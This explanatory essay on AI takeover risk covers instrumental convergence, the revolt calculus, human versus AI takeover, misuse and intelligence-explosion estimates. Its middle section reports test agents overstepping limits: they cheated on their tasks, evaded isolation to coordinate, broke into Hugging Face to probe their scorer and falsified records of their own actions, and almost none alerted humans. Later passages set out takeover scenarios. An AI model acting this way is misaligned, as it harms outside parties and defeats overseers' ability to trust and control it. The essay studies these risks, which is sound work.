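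The usual answer is that developers do not fully control the result. In reinforcement learning, a widely used training method, developers specify a reward and adjust the system so that it earns more. Dung observes that developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless, such as the score in a video game. He considers this some reason to expect skill and goals to be independent in practice. He leaves open whether the same would hold for a system that could do a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

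Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which such training has gone wrong. In one case, the developers specified the wrong reward. They rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to try to win, but it steered in circles because it could collect points that way indefinitely. In the other case, the reward was reasonable, but the system learned a habit that did not suit new conditions. It had to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When its trainers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept wasting effort on shields.

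Both systems were far too weak to hurt anyone, and neither resembled a paperclip maker. But they show that developers can get behaviour they did not intend without anyone having a bad motive. Rendall and colleagues add that reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards.

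An AI might also have no goals in the relevant sense. Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI without such goals is possible and desirable. Joseph Carlsmith replies that systems which pursue goals competently are more useful for complex work, so developers have a reason to build them and may also produce them by accident when training AI for such work. Companies now sell AI agents to carry out long tasks, which suggests that Carlsmith is right about the demand. But these companies also have a strong interest in making their agents considerate of people, so if the training works, the agents' goals should be much less arbitrary than making paperclips.

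### How much power would be useful?

Even supporters of instrumental convergence recognize exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. It also describes a case in which two AIs have the same goal and the weaker might destroy itself so that the stronger could take charge.

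Other critics doubt that AIs would have particular drives, such as the drive to improve themselves. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not control the goals of its improved successor, the same problem people face in building AI. If many AIs reasoned this way, fewer would set off the sudden leap in intelligence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. The argument does not apply to an AI that could edit itself reliably.

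Dmitri Gallow examined several of the supposed drives and concluded that some are plausibly useful for a wide range of goals and others are not. Bales and colleagues note that his negative results assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Real AIs will have a much narrower set, which could make the drives either more or less common than Gallow's results suggest. Goertzel suspects that the whole thesis seems plausible only because people imagine machines to be like themselves.

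Another objection is that an AI would not seek unlimited power, even though power is useful. Money would help an AI prove theorems, but that does not mean the AI would try to own all the money in the world. Acquiring more takes effort and may provoke opposition, and an AI with a modest goal would soon have enough. Making a thousand paperclips requires only a small workshop, and only an AI that always preferred more paperclips to fewer would have a use for the whole planet.

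In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers that a limited goal might not be a reliable safeguard. An AI that had to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. This would happen only if the AI valued a tiny gain in certainty above everything it gave up by checking. Designers could try to specify how much certainty was enough, but they might again get a result they did not intend.

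Even an AI that wanted more resources might not revolt to get them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of aggression depends on how the AI's prospects from cooperation compare with its prospects from fighting. Suppose that cooperation is worth C to the AI, a successful revolt is worth S, a failed one is worth F, and a revolt would succeed with probability p. If the AI maximizes expected value, it revolts only when:

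pS + (1 − p)F > C, or equivalently p > (C − F) / (S − F)

An AI with a modest goal might value cooperating at 95, a successful revolt at 100 and a failed one at 0. It would revolt only if its chance of success were above 95 per cent. A paperclip maker might value cooperating at 1 and taking over the planet at a million. If it also valued failure at 0, it would revolt at any chance of success above one in a million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much an AI's willingness to revolt can depend on whether there is a limit to what it wants.

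Shulman suggests that if people cannot make AI reliably safe, they could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI would gain by cooperating and what it would gain by a successful revolt.

These measures would work best against an AI that might lose. If an AI held a decisive strategic advantage, p would be close to 1 and the condition would reduce to S > C. The AI would then override people whenever it could gain anything by doing so. It might still leave them alone if it would lose more by fighting than the resources were worth, or if it needed their help. But people could no longer deter it, and a small conflict between its goals and theirs might be enough for it to override them.

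Instrumental convergence is most convincing as the modest claim that many AIs would have some reason to acquire resources and avoid interruption. For an AI to have reason to take over the world, it would also need either a goal with no natural limit or so much power that taking over is easy. People might also give an AI a motive to seek power. Rendall and colleagues expect states to want AI that expands their own influence, and such an AI would seek power because its makers had asked it to. They also cite Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

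### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much more evidence about how AI agents behave became available in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

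OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

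The test required agents to break into pieces of software by exploiting a particular weakness in each. Some of these tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents soon found how to get the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An analysis of the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that most had more than one of the following reasons for joining.

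| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to sort the reasons. METR did not have time to check the results closely and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the same inquiry also lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason.

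None of these reasons involves wanting to hurt Hugging Face. The agents harmed a company outside the test because its computers might have contained something useful, much as Hawking's engineer would flood the anthill. This is good evidence that AI can do harm without hostility, and it does not depend on a hypothetical superintelligence.

The agents' reasoning also fits Dung's distinction between knowing what is right and caring about it, because most of them gave the test more weight than their moral understanding. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the attack.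 METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. None alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it.

The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. Agents with many different tasks all sought information, access and computing resources that might be useful later, as Omohundro would have predicted. But they did not all try to protect themselves. Some ran experiments that could help the others, even when this risked failing their own task or ended their run early. They resembled the weaker AI in LessWrong Wiki's example, which gives way to a stronger one, but unlike the AIs in that example, these agents had different tasks. One OpenAI researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behaviour.

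Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which gives her personal view. Compared with the cheating AI developers had reported six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that after another jump of the same size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could bring later, more capable models into it until they controlled the company's research. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

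Cotra has good reason to be struck by the number of agents, their cooperation and the length of their projects, which all went well beyond earlier incidents. But her "50%" is an impression, not a measurement, and her scenario requires agents to develop larger and more lasting aims than any that METR found. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, though some had tampered with records of their own actions to fool the scorer. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour.

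One reader of Cotra's essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and it would not be reassuring if a much more capable AI had a task with no natural end. The aims METR found were narrower. One agent, which had organized much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

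## The view that the holder's motives decide how bad it is

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm without wanting to hurt anyone. Someone who wanted to hurt people could do much worse with the same abilities. Some writers therefore think that once an AI or a person can take over the world, their motives matter most.

### People with cruel traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that a few unusually cruel people could do lasting damage to humanity's future. They mean people with very high levels of some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad.

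- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for personal gain, with little regard for morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, together with a great need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain.

The traits tend to occur together, and many people have them mildly. Someone who flatters the boss or enjoys a rival politician's embarrassment is not dangerous. Althaus and Baumann worry about the few who would enjoy watching torture or kill former friends to stay in power.

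Althaus and Baumann's main examples of malevolent leaders are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler ordered his men to hang the plotters with piano wire and film their deaths. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film. Althaus and Baumann also see malevolent traits in Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Nicolae Ceaușescu and several other dictators.

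Such people may be more common among leaders than in the general population. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power, and a talent for deception can help them get it. When rivals fight for power outside the law, anyone reluctant to betray or murder is at a disadvantage. The most dangerous people may also be the hardest to recognize. Many studies of psychopaths use prisoners, so they miss psychopaths who haven't been caught. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, and Winston Churchill, who knew this, still believed he was right to trust Stalin.

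Technology could make a cruel ruler more dangerous than any in the past. Stalin grew old and died, but a dictator who commanded obedient AI and could upload his mind might rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him. Malevolent people also tend to take more risks and make more threats. If one of them ran an AI project, he might ignore signs that the system was misaligned, so his motives could lead to an AI takeover he never wanted.

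Althaus and Baumann apply the same reasoning to enhanced people. They think it would be crucial to screen the first people to be uploaded, because those uploads could shape everything that followed. They would also want parents who use embryo selection to have extraordinarily intelligent children to avoid embryos with a high genetic risk of psychopathy or sadism. They do not advocate genetic enhancement itself, and they warn that a government could use such methods to breed obedience by treating rebelliousness as a disorder.

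### How much personality explains

Althaus and Baumann raise several objections to their own evidence. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and overlook them in leaders who did good. Power may have made some dictators crueller. Ideology and political instability may also explain the atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann accept that fascism, violent communism and religious fanaticism have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the traits of individual leaders.

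They reply that leaders with the same ideology have behaved very differently. Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm. Cruel people also seem to be drawn to violent ideologies, and can make those ideologies worse once they are in charge. Psychopathy strongly predicts murder, so it would be surprising if it played no part in murder on a larger scale.

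Better evidence that individual leaders matter comes from Jones and Olken (2005), which Althaus and Baumann cite. The study covered national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, so the timing of their replacement was close to random. Economic growth often changed after an autocrat died, but not after a democratic leader did. The study measured growth and not cruelty, but it suggests that a ruler's character matters more when fewer people can overrule him, and a ruler who needed no human helpers would be an extreme case of this.

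The link from particular traits to particular harms is weaker. A list of cruel dictators omits any equally callous leaders who did little damage, and some of the traits may be useful. Althaus and Baumann cite a study by Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012), which found that American presidents with more "fearless dominance", the boldness typical of some psychopaths, tended to get better performance ratings. Althaus and Baumann say they are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders cause wider problems such as wars and arms races.

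### How a minority of candidates becomes a majority of rulers

Cruel people do not have to be common to be a large share of those who seize power. Suppose that 1,000 people are in a position to try and 100 of them have cruel aims. If 1 per cent of the others seize power and the cruel ones are ten times as likely to do so, then 9 of the others and 10 of the cruel ones succeed. Although only 10 per cent of the candidates are cruel, about 53 per cent of the winners are. In general, if q is the cruel share of the candidates and k is how many times as likely they are to seize power, then:

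Cruel share of those who seize power = qk / (qk + 1 − q)

| Cruel share of candidates | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |

Nobody has measured q or k for people who could take over the world, but smaller differences could multiply to make k large. If cruel candidates were five times as likely to try and twice as likely to succeed when they tried, k would be ten.

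The value of k also depends on how people come to power. A coup favours those who are willing to break the law and betray their colleagues, while an election or a careful board of directors might select against them. If cruel candidates were half as likely as others to succeed, they would make up about 5 per cent of the winners in the example. An executive who happened to be in charge when his company pulled ahead would have been chosen by the company's own process, which might be better or worse than chance at keeping out cruel people.

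Althaus and Baumann hope that psychologists can develop tests of malevolence that a clever person cannot fool. A test that excluded 80 per cent of the cruel candidates and wrongly excluded 10 per cent of the rest would reduce the cruel share of the winners from 53 to about 20 per cent. No such test exists. People can lie in interviews and questionnaires, and brain scans would need much more research. A government could also use a test to label its opponents as psychopaths. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours writes that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

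### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

If the people who seize power are often cruel, an AI might rule better than them. Davidson (2025) leans towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, though he presents the essay as a rough note.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. In his view, people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards this. Developers can reward an AI for kindness and honesty, and can watch it far more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, but he admits that developers might accidentally reward a superhuman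 AI for deceiving them.

However, the people and AIs that take over the world will not be average. Davidson thinks this makes the comparison worse for AI, because nobody knows much about what future AIs will value. When values are more uncertain, the worst cases are further from the average. Most people want familiar things, such as love, friendship and pleasure, so human values may vary less than AI values.

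A simple model illustrates the point. Suppose that candidates' values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where a higher number means better values, and that only candidates below a threshold c seize power. The average score of those who do is:

Average score = μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. Suppose people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AIs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and the threshold is −1. The average AI is then better than the average person, but the AIs that seize power average about −2.8, while the people who seize power average about −1.5.

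Davidson doesn't fully trust this kind of model because, he argues, whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. Developers try to give an AI good goals and also to make it corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or switch it off. A takeover would show that they had failed to make it corrigible, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. For example, an AI that cared about human welfare might take over because it thought it could look after people better than they could look after themselves.

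The same selection applies to people, who vary enormously in kindness. Davidson thinks anyone who seized power for himself or a small group would probably be self-obsessed and might have dark traits. Such a person might also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely for an AI. He adds that an AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable, so it would avoid some disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

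He gives two main considerations on the other side. First, people with dark traits often behave badly to get something, so a ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat others. Second, future AIs may not be as nice as current ones. Companies are likely to train them increasingly on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends on success, not kindness. An AI might learn to make steady progress and avoid anything unnecessary. If it took over, it might fill the future with activity of little value to anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this worry, because the agents involved rarely let ethical doubts stop them from trying to pass a test.

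Davidson thinks developers could influence the result by changing the training. For example, an AI that writes code could practise in a simulated company instead of working alone, and people could occasionally check whether it treated its simulated colleagues and customers well.

### What his critics say

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several readers conclude the opposite. One of them, probably Kokotajlo, recalls that staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, often discussed the subject while he was there. He and others concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average, for reasons that Davidson himself gives in the essay, mainly that human values may vary less. After reading the essay, he still thought those reasons favored a human takeover, though with a lot of uncertainty.

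Other readers object that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an AI's goals, because even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might behave well until it could take over. A defender of current models replies that if Claude, Anthropic's AI, were doing this, it should become much less kind when researchers trick it into thinking it controls the world. He asks whether there is any evidence that this happens. Another commenter answers that today's Claude would probably stay in character, but nobody can predict from this what a far more capable system would do.

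Part of the dispute is about how hard AI is to align. If alignment is easy, an AI that took over would probably have absorbed many human values, and Davidson's conclusion is plausible. If it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything. A takeover would be evidence that alignment is hard, which weakens Davidson's case. However, an AI that narrowly escaped control might still keep some of the values its developers tried to give it.

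Even a selfish ruler might want other people to exist. One commenter argues that once people have enough food and shelter, most of what they want, whether it is love or having everyone cower before them, requires other people to be alive. So a human ruler would probably preserve some of what people care about, while an AI with strange goals might preserve nothing. Another commenter doubts this because past conquerors needed other people's cooperation and a ruler with obedient AI would not. He thinks an unconstrained Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity, and that a dictator might find AI companions more attractive, funnier and friendlier than people.

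Two further arguments for preferring a human ruler depend on human limits. People sleep, age and die, and their heirs may be kinder than they were. A cruel dictator might also care only about what happens near him and leave distant places alone. But advanced technology could remove the biological limits, and one reader points out that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might claim even distant resources for himself.

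In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the EA Forum, Barnett questions the preference for human rulers over AI ones. He doubts that people are naturally kinder than an unaligned AI. He would also see some value in satisfying the AI's preferences, even if he strongly disagreed with them. Someone who shares this view has less reason to regard a future run by AIs as a total loss.

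The comparison also assumes we can tell the two kinds of takeover apart. One reader notes that a human ruler would see and decide almost everything with the help of AI, while an AI that took over would have started out inside a human organization. On the evidence so far, Davidson gives good reasons to fear some human rulers more than some AIs, but he doesn't show that the average AI takeover would be better. His argument relies heavily on the behaviour of AIs that could not take over, and nobody has observed one that could.

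### Extinction, tyranny, cruelty and mediocrity

It is hard to judge which takeover would be worse without specifying what could go wrong. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts the disasters that people could cause with AI by whether humanity dies out or survives under a permanent order that prevents it from reaching its potential. That order may be obviously horrible, or it may look acceptable and still waste most of that potential. Deliberate cruelty should be a separate category, because a tyrant can oppress people without wanting them to suffer.

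Each outcome tends to come from a different motive. Extinction is the typical danger from an AI that is indifferent to people and has a use for the resources they need. A human ruler is less likely to want extinction, though Davidson notes that some people may not care whether humanity survives.

Lasting tyranny could satisfy a purely selfish person who wanted to keep control but had no particular wish to hurt anyone. Martin rates the plausibility of a stable worldwide totalitarian regime as low, because totalitarian states have been rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. He regards war as the biggest danger from human misuse of AI, because people have often used new technology destructively in wars. His ratings are first impressions, not based on detailed analysis.

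Deliberate cruelty needs malice, or at least a willingness to use suffering as a threat. Most goals do not require anyone to suffer, so an indifferent AI would have little reason to torture people it could ignore or kill. But Althaus and Baumann warn that an AI might learn to behave like a malevolent person if its training rewarded threats and ruthlessness, or might pick up such habits from cruel people.

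An only partly good motive could lead to a mediocre future. A selfish ruler might let everyone live in comfort but never allow them to govern themselves. An AI with some human values might waste much of the future, though Davidson expects it would still create a great deal that people would consider valuable. Martin's examples include a world that keeps mistreating animals and one where nobody can ever improve on its "okay" values. Many people living in such a world might not think anything had gone wrong.

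People disagree about how to rank these outcomes. One commenter on Davidson's essay thinks death would be better than what some human rulers would do to their subjects. Another thinks almost nothing is as bad as extinction, because survivors of a tyranny might one day recover. Which kind of takeover someone fears more may therefore depend on how bad they think extinction is compared with cruelty.

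For example, suppose that extinction has a value of 0, a mediocre future 30 and the best possible future 100. Suppose also that an AI takeover leads to extinction four times out of five and to a mediocre future otherwise, so its average value is 6, while human rulers produce either a cruel future or a mediocre one. If 5 per cent of human rulers are cruel, a human takeover is better on average as long as the cruel future has a value above −450. If half are cruel, roughly as in the selection example, the value must be above −18. These numbers are invented, but they show how a strong selection effect could make a human takeover worse than an AI takeover for someone who thinks that great suffering is much worse than extinction.

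### When obedience is the danger

An AI that obeys people cannot take over against their will, but it can help one of them take over. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines the conflict between reducing the first risk and reducing the second. An AI that ignores its owner's wishes is a poor tool for a would-be dictator, who could not rely on it to carry out a long plan. Alignment techniques make an AI's behaviour more predictable and useful, so they lower the risk that it will pursue its own goals but may raise the risk that someone will use it to do terrible things.

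Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the conflict depends on whose goals the AI serves, and does not follow from the meaning of "alignment". If an AI serves only its owner, everyone else is at risk. If it gives weight to the interests of every being that matters morally, it should refuse to help one person dominate the rest. An AI might also be aligned well enough not to seize power itself, but not well enough for anyone to use it to seize power. Or a partly aligned AI might follow one catastrophic order and still be liable to turn on its owner later.

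It also matters whether an AI keeps up with changes in what its designers want. A statically aligned AI keeps the goals its designers had at one time, while a dynamically aligned AI changes its goals whenever theirs change. Suppose a company gives an AI the goal of obeying the law, and a new chief executive then decides to stage a coup. A statically aligned AI might refuse to help, while a dynamically aligned one might go along. But if the original goal was mistaken, the statically aligned AI might also resist attempts to correct it.

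Companies often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. They usually aim to make the AI helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes it more useful to everyone, including criminals, and training for harmlessness is supposed to make it refuse dangerous requests. But users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. In constitutional AI, a related method, another AI provides the feedback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that its inventors warned that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

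How easily someone can misuse these techniques depends on their access to the model. Any user can try a manipulative prompt, but retraining requires more access. Representation engineering, which changes an AI's behaviour by altering the patterns of activity inside it, normally requires access that only the developer has. Designers can therefore misuse an AI most easily. They can replace its good goals with their own, or a government can force them to change its goals. Anyone who steals the model's weights has much the same access.

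The table summarizes how Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect several measures to affect the two risks, if the measures work as intended.

| Measure | Risk that AI takes over | Risk that people misuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to follow its user's wishes | Lower | Higher |
| Making AI easy to correct and redirect | Lower | Higher |
| Making AI less able to act on its own | Lower | Higher |
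| Making its behaviour hard to change with manipulative prompts | Higher if its original goals are bad | Lower |
| Slowing the race between companies or states | Lower | Lower |
| Outside risk assessments and clear liability for harm | Lower | Lower |

A highly capable AI with its own firm goals could refuse a dictator's orders, unlike a passive tool. This explains the third row, which may seem odd because an AI that acts on its own sounds more dangerous. The AI would provide this protection only if its developers had succeeded in giving it a goal of resisting misuse. Many customers would not want such a goal, since they are paying for an assistant that does what they ask.

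Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cover only a few techniques and call their conclusions speculative. Their argument is most convincing when the person in charge has bad motives and the skill to retrain the AI. It is weaker for ordinary users, who would have to get past the developer's safeguards to do anything catastrophic.

They put more hope in social measures, such as those in the last two rows, because these rarely reduce one risk by increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is an exception. It lets anyone remove the safeguards, but it also helps independent researchers study safety and may prevent a few people from having the best AI to themselves. Whether publication is wise therefore depends partly on whether many people with unknown motives seem more dangerous than a few people whom nobody could stop.

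## How fast self-improvement could widen a lead

Motives matter most when someone is far enough ahead to act on them without restraint. An AI that improved itself faster and faster could get that far ahead, but one whose progress kept slowing probably could not. Most recent work on this question considers only software. A company can put a better AI to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of construction and manufacturing.

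### When each doubling comes sooner

Researchers measure the strength of this feedback by r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much work AI can do on a fixed stock of computers, and cumulative research effort is all the research that has gone into the software so far.

Suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds any computers. For software efficiency to double once, cumulative effort has to double 1/r times, which multiplies it by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI workforce is also twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so it does any given amount of work in half the time. Together, these two effects give:

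Length of each doubling compared with the one before = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, the same time if r is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as the current pace of software progress in its projection.

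| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 384 years |
| 0.75 | 1.26 times | about 13 years |
| 1 | the same | nearly 4 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | about 26 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 15 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, so a modest change in r determines whether a revolution happens within two years or takes centuries. In terms of Bostrom's equation, r is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant and 0.5 if it rises in proportion to intelligence.

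### How good are the estimates?

Chan and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. The central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three fields. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that returns may be high enough for explosive growth but finds the evidence inconclusive.

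Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. AI would be progressing ten times as fast as now after about a year and a half. This is faster than the formula above implies, because the estimates they use suggest that doubling the research workforce would more than double the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that it would less than double the pace, since researchers often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce exactly doubled the pace, then with the same r each doubling would take 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress would take nearly two years to become ten times as fast.

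The estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from a period when companies were also buying far more computing power, and some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are worth much more at large scale. Researchers may therefore have credited software with gains that depended on hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which is a poor guide to work that companies keep secret.

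Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring all research labour on a single scale, which would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs high enough returns on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

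| | Central estimate of returns | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates are above 1, the level needed for acceleration, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. When Tadepalli ran simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in each input, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. The share ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls about threefold a year, so efficiency doubles every seven or eight months, while Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months.

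The figure of 49 per cent also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, and including it would probably make an explosion less likely. Surveys of AI researchers are also inconclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports one result in which the median respondent gave explosive growth a 20 per cent chance within two years of human-level AI. But according to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of respondents to a 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point.

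### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that there is enough evidence to expect an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper says that extraordinary claims "require extraordinary evidence". Thorstad argues that the leading defenders of the hypothesis assume rapid growth without enough support.

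One of those defenders is the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that if people can build an AI a little better than themselves at designing AI, that AI can build one a little better still, and so on. Thorstad worries that the gains may shrink. If the first step improves the AI by 10 per cent and each later step improves it by half as much as the one before, it will never be more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start.

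Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom's account of recalcitrance. According to an EA Forum summary of the paper, Bostrom uses past improvements in hardware and software to suggest that machine intelligence has doubled every 18 months, which would mean recalcitrance had been falling rapidly. Thorstad replies that 50 years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising.

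Much of the evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020). They found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This finding is a strong objection to Bostrom's version of the argument, because progress that needs ever more researchers does not show that machines are getting easier to improve.

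But it does not show that r is below 1. The number of researchers doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 20 times, which suggests an r of around 5 for chips. That figure is too high for a loop driven by research labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which also pays for equipment. Still, ideas can become much harder to find without slowing growth, provided the research workforce grows as fast as progress allows.

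Whether intelligence has grown slowly also depends on how one measures it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale. Because Elo is logarithmic, a program that gains 100 points a year raises its odds against a fixed opponent by about 78 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. Neither Elo ratings nor odds show how much more AI research a better AI would do, which is what the self-improvement loop depends on.

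In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to Thorstad and other sceptics. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also point to evidence that machine learning could meet the strong version's growth assumptions, and they develop a mathematical model of when it would.

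Thorstad is right that Bostrom and Chalmers did not show that an explosion was likely. The later estimates of r give his opponents evidence they previously lacked, but they are so uncertain that they support little more than treating an explosion as a serious possibility.

### Why the doublings cannot keep getting shorter

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the formula for r implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15.4 months. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so the formula must fail at some point. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks one likely reason is the time it takes to go round the self-improvement loop, which he calls the generation time.

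An AI cannot use an improvement until it has designed it, tested it and perhaps trained a new model. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, each step could take weeks or months. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen in any period, so infinite growth is impossible however large each improvement is.

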